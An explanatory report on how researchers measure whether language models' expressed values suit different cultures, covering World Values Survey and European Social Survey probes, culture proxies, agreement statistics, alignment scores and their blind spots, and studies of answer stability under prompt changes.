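# Measuring whether language models' values suit different cultures: automatic probes and human judgement

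## What is being measured, and why people are replaced as raters

Multicultural value alignment is the degree to which the values a language model expresses suit the members of several cultures. A language model is a program that learns to produce text by training on very large amounts of it, and people in many countries now ask these models for personal advice. A user might write that her mother can no longer live alone and ask whether to move her into a care home. If the model answers that professional care is sensible and that the user has her own life to lead, its answer rests on a view of family duty, and such views differ sharply between countries.

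The World Values Survey (WVS), a repeated international survey of beliefs and values, measures the size of this difference. Respondents rate their agreement on a five-point scale with the statement "Adult children have the duty to provide long-term care for their parents" (wording from *Family policy from a global perspective*). The International Household Survey Network (IHSN) publishes the raw counts, in which 98% of Chinese respondents (IHSN, *World Values Survey*, 2023) and 12% of Dutch respondents (IHSN, *World Values Survey*, 2024) agree or agree strongly.

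| Respondents | Agree strongly | Agree | Neither | Disagree | Disagree strongly | Average (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China, 2018 | 62.0% | 36.2% | 0.6% | 0.9% | 0.0% | 1.40 |
| Taiwan, 2019 | 21.3% | 53.3% | 12.8% | 11.9% | 0.7% | 2.17 |
| Germany, 2017–18 | 10.5% | 37.2% | 15.1% | 28.2% | 8.0% | 2.86 |
| Netherlands, 2022 | 2.1% | 9.8% | 28.4% | 35.0% | 19.3% | 3.63 |

The percentages are unweighted, and the averages leave out people who gave no usable answer.

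The care-home advice would probably suit most of the Dutch respondents and bother most of the Chinese ones, but this is a guess, since a person can believe in the duty and meet it by paying for a good home. Models do seem to lean toward personal autonomy. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, gave Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash ten dilemmas, including one in which an eldest child has a career opportunity abroad and ageing parents who need regular support. Another language model scored the advice for its stress on personal autonomy, and the average across all ten was about 4.6 out of 5. This score doesn't measure how people in any country would receive the advice. The review *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025) also reports a persistent tilt toward Western liberal norms.

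### Values and the questionnaires that measure them

In most of this research, a value is a motivation that guides a person's decisions across many situations. Wanting to honour tradition and wanting to choose one's own course are both values, and they may conflict in a decision such as whether a mother should move in March.

That definition comes from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, whose theory sorts such motivations into ten basic values, among them tradition, conformity, security, benevolence and self-direction. A later version has 19, and *Towards Cross-lingual Values Judgment* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses it to organise its test material. These values are usually measured with the Portrait Values Questionnaire, in which each item describes a fictional person and respondents mark how much that person is like them.

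Geert Hofstede's framework describes national cultures. *From Instructions to Intrinsic Human Values* (2023) lists the framework's 24 questions and six dimensions: power distance (how far people accept unequal power), individualism, uncertainty avoidance (discomfort with ambiguity), masculinity (valuing competition and achievement over care and modesty), long-term orientation, and indulgence (favouring free enjoyment over restraint).

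The World Values Survey (WVS) is more a survey programme than a theory. The political scientist Ronald Inglehart founded it in 1981, and it has since operated in more than 120 societies. Its seventh wave ran from 2017 to 2022. Inglehart and Christian Welzel condensed a small set of its questions into two axes, one running from traditional to secular-rational values and the other from survival to self-expression values. Each country is a point on the resulting Inglehart–Welzel map. Researchers can also place a language model on the map, as Johnson (2026) did in *Measuring the Machine* with two sizes of Google's PaLM.

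A question in these instruments may not measure the same thing everywhere, a problem that predates language models and that survey researchers call a lack of measurement invariance. Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, cite work cautioning that WVS value scales do not support meaningful comparison outside advanced post-industrial democracies. They report stronger cross-national results for the short Schwartz questionnaire in the European Social Survey. Survey answers also go out of date. *Attitudes Towards Filial Responsibility in 11 European Countries* found that support for filial duty fell between 2001 and 2017 in every country studied except Great Britain.

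### Country and language as stand-ins for culture

None of these frameworks establishes where one culture ends and another begins, and most studies don't try to. Instead, they use a proxy for culture that is easy to record. Of the papers that *CultureMINE* (2026) surveyed, 72.8% use language as the main proxy, 22.2% use a country or region, and 5% use something else. Language and country are convenient because researchers can translate prompts and national surveys are already sorted by country. *Investigating Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (2024) states the assumption that a language can represent its dominant culture, and acknowledges that French then mostly represents France and hardly Senegal.

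Populations that share a language can answer the care question very differently. Mandarin is the main language of both China and Taiwan, yet 62% agree strongly in IHSN's Chinese file and 21% in its Taiwanese file. A study that prompted in Mandarin and compared the replies with "Chinese values" would have to choose between these populations. *Self-Pluralising Culture Alignment for Large Language Models* (2024) adds the reverse case of the Nordic countries, where several languages express one culture. The paper also points out that a model may be worse at some languages, and a test would then confuse poor fluency with poor cultural fit.

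Generalising across a region is also unreliable. Japan differs from China on this question. Dentsu Institute's *9 Distinctive Trends in Japan* (2021) reports that Japanese respondents consider family important but have a low sense of duty to provide long-term care for parents. *Hire Your Anthropologist!* (2025) criticises one benchmark for putting Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand under a single label, and objects more generally that grouping people by country hides ethnic, linguistic and religious differences.

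A person's country matters a good deal to how closely a model's survey answers match their own, but it leaves most of the variation unexplained. Wightman and colleagues scored this match for each of 50,116 Europeans and Israelis. Country of residence alone explained between 7.3% and 27.8% of the variation in scores, depending on the model. Adding 15 social characteristics, such as education, income and religion, raised the highest figure to 42.8%, which still left more than half unexplained. Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, found something similar in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. On the Schwartz questionnaire, the typical gap between demographic groups within a culture was 0.306, compared with 0.354 between cultures.

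Researchers who group raters by country must still decide how to assign each person to one. *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (2026) tested whether a rater's cultural zone helps predict their ratings. In one dataset, it helped when the zone was based on country of birth (p = 0.003) but not when it was based on nationality (p = 0.344). People may also define their own culture by something other than country. After a global survey on what culture means to respondents, van Liemt, Shelby and colleagues (2026), in *Cultural Perspectives and Expectations for Generative AI*, recommended giving priority to dimensions such as religion and tradition. *Towards Measuring and Modeling "Culture" in LLMs* (2024) notes that researchers take their categories largely from Western debates about diversity and so tend to miss caste. *Toward Culturally Grounded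 Natural Language Processing* (2026) treats proxies as giving only a partial view of a culture, which seems right, since a result about "Germany" describes the people a survey organisation reached there.

### Three things called alignment

Papers use "alignment" to mean matching a population's average answer, matching its whole spread of answers, or producing answers that its members judge acceptable. A model can succeed at one of these and fail at another. Germany is a good test case because its respondents are divided.

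A model can match a country's average answer while badly misrepresenting how people's answers are spread. In IHSN's German file the mean answer is 2.86, so a model that always replied "neither agree nor disagree" (3 on the scale) would match it almost perfectly. But only 15% of Germans chose that answer, while about 48% agreed and 36% disagreed.

Scoring the distance to each individual does not remove the problem. On the German figures, always answering "neither" gives an answer 1.04 scale points from the typical respondent, while always giving the most popular answer, "agree", gives one 1.07 points away, so the midpoint scores better although few people hold that view. This may matter in practice, because the two of ten models that Wightman and colleagues single out for tending to answer at the midpoint, Claude Opus 4.7 and Mistral Large, also have the highest overall scores. The paper's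 checks suggest that extreme answering by respondents does not explain its main findings about which groups fit best, but the ranking of models is harder to trust.

Matching the spread is more demanding, because a model's answers over many runs would have to divide roughly as the population's do. Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025), in *Multilingual != Multicultural*, use a simplified version in which they compare the share of people in favour on each topic with the share of model-written responses in favour. Yao and colleagues also define their target as the distribution of judgements in a community. A model can choose the majority's option and still miss this target, as Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea (2026), in *Whose Norms?*, found when they asked people and models whether to follow a local custom or a personal preference. On questions about what one would do oneself, the Qwen model often picked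 the most popular option but was among the worst at matching the share of people who picked it.

A model that reproduced the spread of German answers exactly would also get the German average right, but it could still fail its users. Each user sees one reply. If the model draws that reply at random from the national distribution, a German who believes in the duty of care would get advice against it more than a third of the time. People on both sides might accept a reply that sets out what care at home would demand, describes what a good care home offers and asks what the mother wants, but that reply matches no point on the survey scale.

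Acceptability is hard to measure because people rarely judge a response on its values alone. Yao and colleagues examined the reasons people gave for preferring one model response to another in conversations about values or controversial subjects. Only 11.4% of the feedback cited agreement with values, while 55.7% mentioned helpfulness and 29.5% factual accuracy. A high rating may just mean that the answer was useful, so researchers who want people to judge values have to ask them to do so explicitly.

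### The cost of asking people

Asking people takes a lot of work. To cover only four cultures, all Asian, Yao and colleagues recruited more than 700 participants, at least 150 for each culture. They screened candidates on nationality, ethnicity, residence, length of residence, primary language, family background and self-described identity, then sampled across age, gender, region and ethnic group.

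Human rating takes more work when it covers many languages and annotators need training. Chen and colleagues built a set of 4,750 question-and-answer pairs in 14 languages. Their annotators first decided whether an issue was global or regional and whether a recognised norm existed, then checked for a list of problems ranging from one-sided persuasion to invented facts. Because even knowledgeable people can miss problems, five language models rechecked the answers that had passed, and the annotators reviewed an answer again if at least four models objected.

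Each answer needs more than one rater, because members of the same culture disagree. Borah and colleagues recruited 200 people in five countries and collected 4,098 valid judgements on 63 scenarios. Researchers also need new ratings for each model release, because each model writes different answers. If they want five raters in each of ten cultures to judge 200 answers, they need 10,000 ratings per release. Wightman and colleagues, by contrast, could compare ten models with 50,116 people without interviewing anyone, because the European Social Survey had already interviewed them.

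This is the appeal of an automatic probe, which scores a model's values without a person rating its answers during the test. Five kinds are in use. The simplest puts survey questions to the model and compares its answers with people's. A value embedding is a list of numbers computed from a model's answers, meant to place answers that express similar values close together. With an activation probe, researchers try to read a value from the model's internal numerical states instead of its text. In a scenario test, researchers give the model a concrete dilemma, such as the care home, and record what it recommends. An LLM judge is a second language model that rates the first one's output.

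Every automatic probe still needs a human reference, such as survey answers or ratings, to check whether its scores mean what they appear to mean. Using models to simulate people is a poor substitute for this reference. Yao and colleagues found that simulated community members varied less than real ones and resembled some subgroups more than others.

### Reliability, validity and agreement

A measurement is reliable if it gives the same result when irrelevant conditions change, such as the wording of a prompt. Rystrøm and colleagues checked this by correlating a model's stances across repeated questions on the same topics. The correlations were between 0.66 and 0.84 for resampled human survey data and lower for the models.

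Construct validity is whether a test measures what it is said to measure, and a reliable test can lack it. Yao and colleagues tried to predict, from participants' answers to the Schwartz questionnaire, which of two values the same people would put first in a concrete situation. The predictions were right about 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The questionnaire may well describe a person's general outlook, but it is weak evidence of what that person would want a model to say about the care home.

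Several statistics express how well two sets of scores agree. Pearson correlation, written r, runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line:

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[Σ(x − x̄)² · Σ(y − ȳ)²]

Here x and y are the two scores for each answer, and x̄ and ȳ are their averages. The two LLM judges in Jeripity Venkata's study had r = 0.575. Its square is 0.33, so a straight-line fit to one judge's scores accounts for about a third of the variation in the other's. Even a much higher r would not have shown that either judge agreed with people. Jeripity Venkata also warns that both judges may share the bias they are scoring.

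Correlation also ignores a constant gap. If people give three answers 3, 4 and 5 and a judge gives them 2, 3 and 4, r is a perfect 1. The intraclass correlation, in the version that tests for absolute agreement, counts the gap as error:

ICC = variance between answers / (variance between answers + variance between raters + leftover variance)

In this example the three variances are 1, 0.5 and 0, so the ICC is 0.67. Another version of the ICC ignores constant gaps and would give 1, so a reported ICC means little unless the reader knows which version was used.

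For labels such as "acceptable" and "unacceptable", researchers often use Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two raters each call 90 of 100 answers acceptable, and they give the same label to 84. Two people who assigned labels at random in those proportions would both say "acceptable" 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9) and both say "unacceptable" 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1), so they would agree 82% of the time by chance. Kappa is therefore (0.84 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.11. The raters agreed on rejecting only two answers and disagreed on 16 others.

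Kappa can be low even when raters mostly agree if nearly everything gets the same label, so some researchers prefer statistics that are less sensitive to this. Borah and colleagues checked the quality of their scenarios and reported 96.3% raw agreement and a prevalence-adjusted kappa of 0.926. With two labels, the adjusted version sets chance agreement at one half. For the two raters above, it gives 0.68 instead of 0.11 on the same hundred answers.

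## Giving language models the World Values Survey

*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) was an early use of survey questions as an automatic probe. It gave nine models 1,498 questions from polls by the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, and compared their answers with those of the American public and of 60 groups within it. On most topics, the models differed from the public about as much as Democrats and Republicans differ from each other on climate change.

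In *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) extended the method to other countries. Their dataset, GlobalOpinionQA, has 2,556 questions, 353 from the WVS and the rest from Pew's international polls. They tested one model, made by Anthropic, and found its answers closest to those of respondents in the United States, Canada, Australia and parts of Europe and South America. When they asked the questions in Russian, the answers still resembled American opinion more than Russian opinion. When they asked how someone from Russia would respond, the answers moved toward Russian opinion but could overshoot badly. On sex between unmarried adults, the model put 73.9% of its probability on "morally unacceptable" and 0.5% on "morally acceptable", while about 31% of Russian respondents called it unacceptable and 42% acceptable.

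### From a questionnaire to a spread of answers

Later studies mostly follow the same procedure. Researchers choose questions, put them to the model, convert its output into a distribution over the answer options, and compare that distribution with each country's.

Studies that report alignment with the WVS usually use different sets of questions, even when they all draw on the seventh wave. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026) uses 101 questions. Libovický (2026), in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, kept 143, and Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Alignment*, kept 223.

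Many survey questions also make little sense for a model. Libovický dropped those about income, health and personal experience, and changed phrases such as "your life" to "human life" so that models would refuse less often. These changes are sensible, but the rewording means that people answered about their own lives while models answered about human life in general.

Refusals also make it harder to compare models. When Wightman and colleagues put European Social Survey questions to ten models, Claude Opus 4.7 refused or gave no valid answer 20.8% of the time, compared with 0.8% for Mistral Large. To compare all ten on equal terms, the researchers left out eight questions that at least one model never answered. Most of these were about controversial topics or specific institutions, so the comparison may omit some of the questions on which people disagree most.

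### Three ways of reading an answer

A language model writes by giving a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one) and then picking a token. Researchers can read its answer to a survey question from those probabilities or from the finished text. Shen, Singh and colleagues compared the three commonly used methods in *Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies* (2025).

With option-token probabilities, the researcher labels the options A, B, C and D and looks up how likely the model is to write each letter next. The model's raw scores for the letters, called logits, become shares that add up to 1:

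p(A) = exp(l_A) / [exp(l_A) + exp(l_B) + exp(l_C) + exp(l_D)]

Here l_A is the logit for the letter A. This method takes little compute because a single run gives the whole spread of probabilities. It works badly if the model would normally begin with something like "My answer is", because the letters' probabilities then describe a reply that it would rarely give. Some models also give a higher probability to the letter with a space in front, which is a different token. Shen and colleagues found that looking up the wrong version could change the chosen answer on more than half of the questions.

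The second method uses the perplexity of the whole option, for example "A. Strongly agree". Perplexity measures how unlikely a text is under the model, averaged over its tokens. For an option of n tokens with probabilities p₁ to pₙ:

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

Each option's share is its inverse perplexity divided by the sum of the inverse perplexities of all the options. Averaging over tokens in this way can change the spread considerably. Suppose there are two options, and the model gives the letter A a probability of 64% and B 4%, then gives the remaining words of each option a probability of 100%. Based on the letters alone, A's share is 94%. If each option is four tokens long, the inverse perplexities are 0.89 and 0.45, and A's share falls to 67%. This flattening may partly explain why Shen and colleagues found that perplexity gave the steadiest spreads when they changed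 the question format.

Repeated sampling, in which the researcher asks the same question many times and counts the answers, is closest to what users see. It is also the usual choice for closed models such as ChatGPT, whose makers do not release the full probabilities. However, it can easily miss rare answers. Shen and colleagues calculate that an option with a probability of 10% has an 81% chance of never appearing in five samples at a common setting. Libovický needed about 100 samples for a stable comparison of averages and several hundred for spreads, while most earlier studies had used between one and ten.

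Some researchers save effort by having the model always write its most likely next token instead of sampling, but this can distort the results. Libovický let the small model Mistral 7B reason before answering and measured the mean squared difference between its answers and the American averages, with every question rescaled from 0 to 1. The difference was 0.022 with sampling and 0.188 when the model always chose the most likely token. For comparison, the difference between the German and Iranian populations was 0.069.

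### The alignment score and its blind spots

Once researchers have the distributions of people's answers and the model's answers over the same options, they need to measure how far apart the two are. Santurkar and colleagues wanted a measure that takes the order of the options into account. If everyone in a country answers "a great deal", a model that always answers "a fair amount" is closer than one that always answers "not at all". Many standard measures, including the Jensen–Shannon distance that Durmus and colleagues used, treat the two models as equally wrong.

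The earth mover's distance (EMD) avoids this problem. It is the least work needed to turn one spread into the other, where moving 1% of the answers by one option costs 0.01. The alignment score, in the notation of Shen and colleagues, is:

a = 1 − EMD / (N − 1)

N is the number of options, and N − 1 is the largest possible EMD, so the score runs from 0 to 1. The spreads in this example are invented.

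| Source of answers | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 | Option 4 | Score against country A | Score against country B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 50% | 30% | 15% | 5% | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| Country B | 40% | 35% | 18% | 7% | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| Model | 10% | 20% | 40% | 30% | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Always option 1 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| Random choice | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 0.75 | 0.81 |

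The EMD is the sum of the gaps between the two spreads' running totals, counted from left to right. Country A's totals after each of the first three options are 50%, 80% and 95%, and the model's are 10%, 30% and 70%. The gaps are 40, 50 and 25 percentage points, so the EMD is 1.15. Dividing this by 3 and subtracting the result from 1 gives 0.62.

The model scores 0.67 against country B, so its scores against the two countries differ by only about 0.06. That is the largest difference possible here, because a model's scores against two countries can never differ by more than 1 minus the countries' score against each other. When a paper reports nearly equal scores for two countries, this may only mean that the countries gave similar answers.

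The last two rows of the table are more worrying because we can't tell the two models apart from their scores alone. A model that always picks option 1 shows no diversity, yet it scores 0.75 against country A, well above the model that uses every option. A model that picks at random also scores 0.75.

The real answers to the question about caring for parents show how these scores can mislead. China and the Netherlands score only 0.44 against each other. A model that always replied "neither agree nor disagree" would score 0.60 against China, 0.73 against Taiwan, 0.74 against Germany and 0.77 against the Netherlands. A researcher could easily mistake this ranking for a Western bias, although the model has taken no position on the duty to care for parents.

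### Does better Dutch bring a model closer to Dutch values?

Rystrøm and colleagues asked whether models that get better at a language also get closer to the values of its speakers. They tested Google's Gemma 2 in three sizes (2, 9 and 27 billion parameters) and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o in English, Danish, Dutch and Portuguese. For the human reference, they took 35 topics from the joint dataset of the WVS and the European Values Study, such as abortion, cheating on taxes and whether men make better political leaders.

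They described a researcher who interviews ten representative citizens about a topic, and asked the models to summarise the interviews. They did not ask for the models' own opinions because direct questions tend to produce too much agreement and don't resemble normal use. The prompt names no country, so its language is the only hint about who the citizens are. Five wordings of each topic and ten of the prompt gave 1,750 combinations, from which they drew 300 for each model and language. Between 111 and 299 of the replies were usable, depending on the model and language.

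GPT-3.5 Turbo then labelled each interview as for the topic, against it or neither, so this survey probe also relies on an LLM judge. The researchers used Spearman correlation, which is Pearson correlation applied to ranks, to compare the share of interviews in favour of each topic with the share in favour in each country. A model scores 1 if it puts the 35 topics in the same order of popularity as the Danes do, even if all its percentages are too high. The OpenAI models' replies in all four languages cost about $14.

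For the Gemma models, better language ability went with better alignment in all four languages. The OpenAI models were much less regular.

| Prompt language | Effect of language ability on alignment, OpenAI models | Models (of six) closer to US values than to local values |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.11 (p = 0.04) | 6 |
| Portuguese | 0.089 (p = 0.10) | 0 |
| Danish | 0.009 (p = 0.89) | 3 |
| Dutch | −0.19 (p = 0.004) | 5 |

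"Local" here means the countries where people speak the language natively, so for English it includes several besides the United States.

The negative Dutch result rests on only three models. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o have almost the same average on the four Dutch benchmarks of language ability (71.7% and 71.4%), so the slope essentially reflects the difference between GPT-3.5 Turbo and the other two. It is safer to conclude that better language skills do not guarantee better alignment.

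The low overall level of alignment seems more important. Even the best scores were only around 0.4, while the countries' own survey results mostly correlate with each other at between 0.7 and 0.95 (by Pearson correlation, so the comparison is rough). Survey results from most of the other countries would probably predict Danish opinion better than any of the six models. Some of the low alignment is due to noise in the models' answers. An inconsistent model's answers cannot correlate strongly with any survey results, and a model's consistency across repeated questions predicted its alignment better than its language ability did.

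The interview prompt partly tests knowledge of public opinion, since the model has to imagine what citizens would say. A model could describe Danish views accurately and still give every Danish user the same American-sounding advice. All six models also date from 2024 or earlier, so their scores are mostly of historical interest.

### Answers that bunch around an average

If models have learned about national differences, their answers should vary when researchers ask them to speak for different countries. Sukiennik, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM*, tested this with Hofstede's 24 questions instead of the WVS. They told ten models to answer as an average person from each of 20 countries, in each of 20 languages. The answers for all the countries clustered near the middle of almost every dimension, while the real countries differed much more.

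This bunching makes plain distance a poor guide to which countries a model represents well. India ranked best by that measure, but its real scores are close to the average of all 20 countries, so a model with no information about India would also do well.

Sukiennik and colleagues propose a correction called the deviation ratio:

deviation ratio = (country's average distance from the global average) / (model's average distance from the country)

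Both distances use the survey's six dimensions. The paper's text describes the top line as the model's distance from the global average, but its formula uses the country's own distance, and this report follows the formula.

A model that always gave the global average would have a ratio of 1 for every country, because it would be exactly as far from each country as the global average is. The United States scored 1.99, far ahead of Germany at 1.13, and only Japan, India and Spain also scored above 1. China scored 0.87, and Bangladesh scored lowest, at 0.59. If the published figures follow the formula, the models represented 15 of the 20 countries less accurately than a fixed global average would have.

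The ratio is better at showing whether a model adapts to a country than whether it suits the people there. Suppose one country is 5 points from the global average and the model's answers are off by 10, while another is 30 points from the average and the answers are off by 20. The second country has the higher ratio, 1.5 compared with 0.5, even though the model's answers are closer to people's values in the first.

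Other studies find the same compression with different questions. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) compares survey results with four models' estimates of how societies judge everyday behaviour. The estimates varied between societies only about half as much as the survey answers did (47% to 54%, after correcting for sampling noise). *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026) reports that models told to play a person from a given country move toward that country's position on the Inglehart–Welzel map but stop short of it. Their answers were also much more concentrated than those of real respondents.

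*LLMs and Cultural Values* (2025) tested ten models in 11 languages on 63 questions from the Hofstede and WVS questionnaires. Asking a model to take a country's perspective improved alignment more than asking in that country's language, and doing both worked no better than naming the country in English. Whatever the prompt, the models stayed closest to the Netherlands, Germany, the United States and Japan. Their answers were fairly neutral on most topics but progressive on some, such as social tolerance. The neutrality may partly explain the ranking, since a fixed neutral answer also fits the Dutch and the Germans best of the four populations compared on the care question.

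### Diversity across cultures, and patterns within them

Alignment scores compare a model with one culture at a time. To find out whether a model keeps cultures distinct from each other, Xu and colleagues also measured what they call value diversity. They gave copies of the same model different cultural identities, had each copy answer the 223 WVS questions, and calculated how far apart the copies were. For two copies with answers x and y, the distance is:

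D(x, y) = √[Σ(xₖ − yₖ)²] / √[ΣΔₖ²]

Here k runs over the questions and Δₖ is the largest possible gap on question k. The diversity score is the average distance over all pairs, multiplied by 100. Alignment uses the same distance, but between each copy and the most common answers in its country.

The study covers 18 models and 19 cultures, but its main comparison uses only Brazil, China, Mexico, Nigeria and New Zealand. The most common human answers in these five countries have a diversity of 44.07. Every model scored lower, with Gemini 2.5 Pro closest at 36.12, Claude Opus 4.7 at 28.44 and GPT-5.4 at 25.06. Random variation between runs could alone produce a diversity of about 7 to 15, so these scores probably overstate how much the models' answers differ between cultures. The models still had lower diversity than people when other sets of five cultures were chosen from the 19.

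Diversity and alignment were largely uncorrelated across the 18 models (r = −0.12). Grok 3 was well aligned but gave similar answers for all five cultures, while Gemini 2.5 Pro gave more varied answers that matched the countries less well. With so few models, the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.56 to 0.37, so there could still be a real trade-off or a modest positive link. The two measures also can't be fully independent, because a model that matched every country perfectly would have exactly the human level of diversity.

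The human figure may also exaggerate the differences between countries. If 51% of people in one country agree with a statement and 51% in another disagree, the most common answers differ even though the two populations answered almost identically. Some of the 44 points may come from such close splits. Comparing the full distributions of answers would show how many.

A model could match the distribution of answers to every question in every country and still misrepresent the people, because their answers to different questions are correlated. Suppose half of a country's respondents want religion to play a larger role in society, half think mothers of young children should stay at home, and these are mostly the same people. A model whose runs gave the two answers independently would match both percentages and earn a perfect alignment score, but its runs would combine the two views less often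 than the respondents do.

Libovický measures this with the self-correlation distance. He treats each run of the questionnaire as one respondent and calculates the correlation between every pair of questions, once for the model and once for the human population. He then combines the squared differences between the two tables of correlations into a single number. Distances between human populations ranged from 0.64 (China and Iran) to 0.95 (the United States and Iran). Distances between the models and human populations ranged from about 1.1 to 2.1.

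With sampling and reasoning, Mistral 7B had the best averages, about as close to American averages as Western countries are to one another, but it did poorly on this test, with a self-correlation distance of 1.62. Its answers predicted one another better than a real person's would. Llama 3 8B matched the averages less well (0.059 against Mistral's 0.022) but the pattern of correlations somewhat better (1.29).

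These models were small and are now old. Their answers may also look more rigid than they are, because each run put all the questions in one conversation, and the earlier answers may have made later ones more consistent with them. Even so, any measure that takes questions one at a time will miss the links between them.

### Comparing models with 50,116 individuals

Wightman and colleagues scored each respondent separately instead of using national averages. They used the European Social Survey rather than the WVS, partly because the WVS's questions and published results were probably in the models' training data. The European survey covered 29 European countries and Israel in 2023 and 2024. They asked ten models 47 questions about values and opinions, in English, 20 times each, and took each model's most common answer. To score a respondent on a question, they divided the gap between the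 respondent's answer and the model's by the number of options, then subtracted the result from 1. They then averaged these scores.

Averaged over the ten models, Swedes had the highest alignment and Bulgarians the lowest, with a gap of 0.09, or a little under half a step on a five-point question. The widest gap for any single social characteristic was smaller, at 0.051. It was between religious groups, with Protestants at the top and Muslims and Eastern Orthodox Christians at the bottom. People who found it hard to live on their income had lower alignment than those who lived comfortably.

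The researchers tested whether the differences between countries arise from who lives there, for example because Sweden has more graduates. They reweighted each country's respondents to give every country a similar social make-up, and the differences hardly shrank. For Claude Opus 4.6, the standard deviation of the country averages fell from 0.0315 to 0.0294.

Country alone explained 7.3% of individual variation for Mistral Large, the lowest share, 27.8% for Claude Opus 4.6, the highest, and between 15% and 22% for the other eight models. For every model, country explained about as much as, or more than, all 15 social characteristics combined. Mistral Large's low figure may not be a strength, because the two models that tend to answer at the midpoint, Mistral Large and Claude Opus 4.7, also show the smallest differences between countries.

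The result also depends on what counts as a value. When the researchers used only the 21 questions from the Schwartz questionnaire, which describe general motivations, country explained much less of the variation for most models, including those from OpenAI and DeepSeek. The full set also includes questions on topics such as adoption by gay couples, European unification and climate change, where national politics and media probably have more influence.

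### What survey answers can stand in for

Survey data are a good human reference for what people say they believe. Researchers can use them to check whether a model describes Nigerian opinion accurately, exaggerates Russians' views, or fails to distinguish between 20 countries. A small panel of raters could not replace samples of this size and quality.

Survey scores are much weaker evidence of whether people would accept a model's answer, because the respondents never saw one. Durmus and colleagues acknowledge that the surveys were not designed for testing language models and that their construct validity for this purpose is limited. To infer acceptability from the scores, one has to assume that the model's survey answers predict its advice, and that people's survey answers predict which advice they would welcome.

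Shen and colleagues tested the first of these assumptions. They used GPT-4 Turbo to write everyday scenarios for WVS questions, each with two actions that reflect opposite values. In one, a spouse suggests taking elderly parents into the couple's home, and the main character either prepares a room or proposes assisted living nearby. Models rated how much they favoured each action. In most cases, the correlation between these ratings and the models' survey answers was 0.1 to 0.3, and for some smaller models it was absent or negative. The link therefore looks weak, although the researchers did not check every scenario by hand, and rating an action is not quite the same as giving advice.

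The second assumption also looks weak, because Yao and colleagues did barely better than guessing when they predicted people's concrete choices from those people's questionnaire answers. A close match may not be desirable either. Santurkar and colleagues point out that matching a group's opinions can mean matching racist ones, and they offer their scores as a way to understand models, not as a target to maximise.

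## Whether survey scores reflect the model or the questionnaire

An alignment score describes a model only if a slightly different questionnaire would have given much the same score. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) tested this on five models: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (the October 2024 version), Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large 2411. For most experiments, they averaged three runs at temperature zero, the setting that minimises randomness in a model's choice of words, so chance can explain little of what they found.

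The paper identifies three assumptions behind most survey studies of models. Stability means that a model's answers stay the same when only the presentation of a question changes. Extrapolability means that a model aligned with a culture on a few issues will be aligned with it on others. Steerability means that a prompt can reliably make a model take a given culture's perspective. The paper concludes that none of these holds in general, although the evidence against some is stronger than against others.

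### Reordered options and rewritten cover letters

The researchers tested whether the models' answers stayed stable when a question's format changed but its meaning did not. They used 180 questions from GlobalOpinionQA, each with four ordered options and complete data for 15 countries. They put every question to the models with the options in one order and then in reverse. In a separate comparison, the models answered with either an option's number or its full text.

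On a scale from 0 to 1, answers from the 15 countries had a standard deviation of 0.114, which is roughly how far a typical country lies from the international average. The changes in presentation often shifted the models' answers by more than that, so a researcher could reach a different conclusion about which country a model resembles just by reversing the options. The experiment didn't measure how much the same changes would shift people's answers, so it doesn't show that models' answers are less stable than people's.

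The researchers also looked for values that a model might show in its decisions. They had GPT-4o rewrite cover letters from a set of 813 for technology jobs, producing pairs with contrasting tones, such as individualist and collectivist. They used 100 pairs for each of Hofstede's six dimensions. The models being tested either compared the two letters or rated each one separately. They gave reasons before the rating or gave only a rating, used a scale of four, five or six points, and answered as a hiring manager, a job applicant or a career coach.

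Asking for reasons had the largest effect, 0.770 for long-term orientation. The assigned role affected three dimensions (by 0.293 to 0.367), while the number of points on the scale made little difference (all effects were below 0.09). None of the four changes had much effect on power distance preferences.

The effect sizes are hard to interpret because the published formula multiplies each condition's average by its share of the ratings before subtracting. Two conditions with the same average but different numbers of ratings would therefore still show an effect. This may be why the effect of asking for reasons was highly significant for masculinity, at 0.283, but not statistically significant for uncertainty avoidance, where it was slightly larger, at 0.298. Some of the changes are also more substantial than reversing a list. People judge things differently when they see them side by side,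 and a career coach may have good reasons to like a letter that a hiring manager would not.

### Groups of countries, and prompts that name one

To test extrapolability, the researchers asked whether a few of Hofstede's dimensions are enough to tell which countries belong together. Each model answered the 24 Hofstede questions for 13 of 65 countries, prompted to take each country's perspective. An algorithm then grouped the countries by their scores on all six dimensions, and again on every smaller combination. Groups based on few dimensions matched the full grouping about as well as random groups would, but with many more dimensions, agreement rose above 0.8 on an index where 1 is a perfect match.

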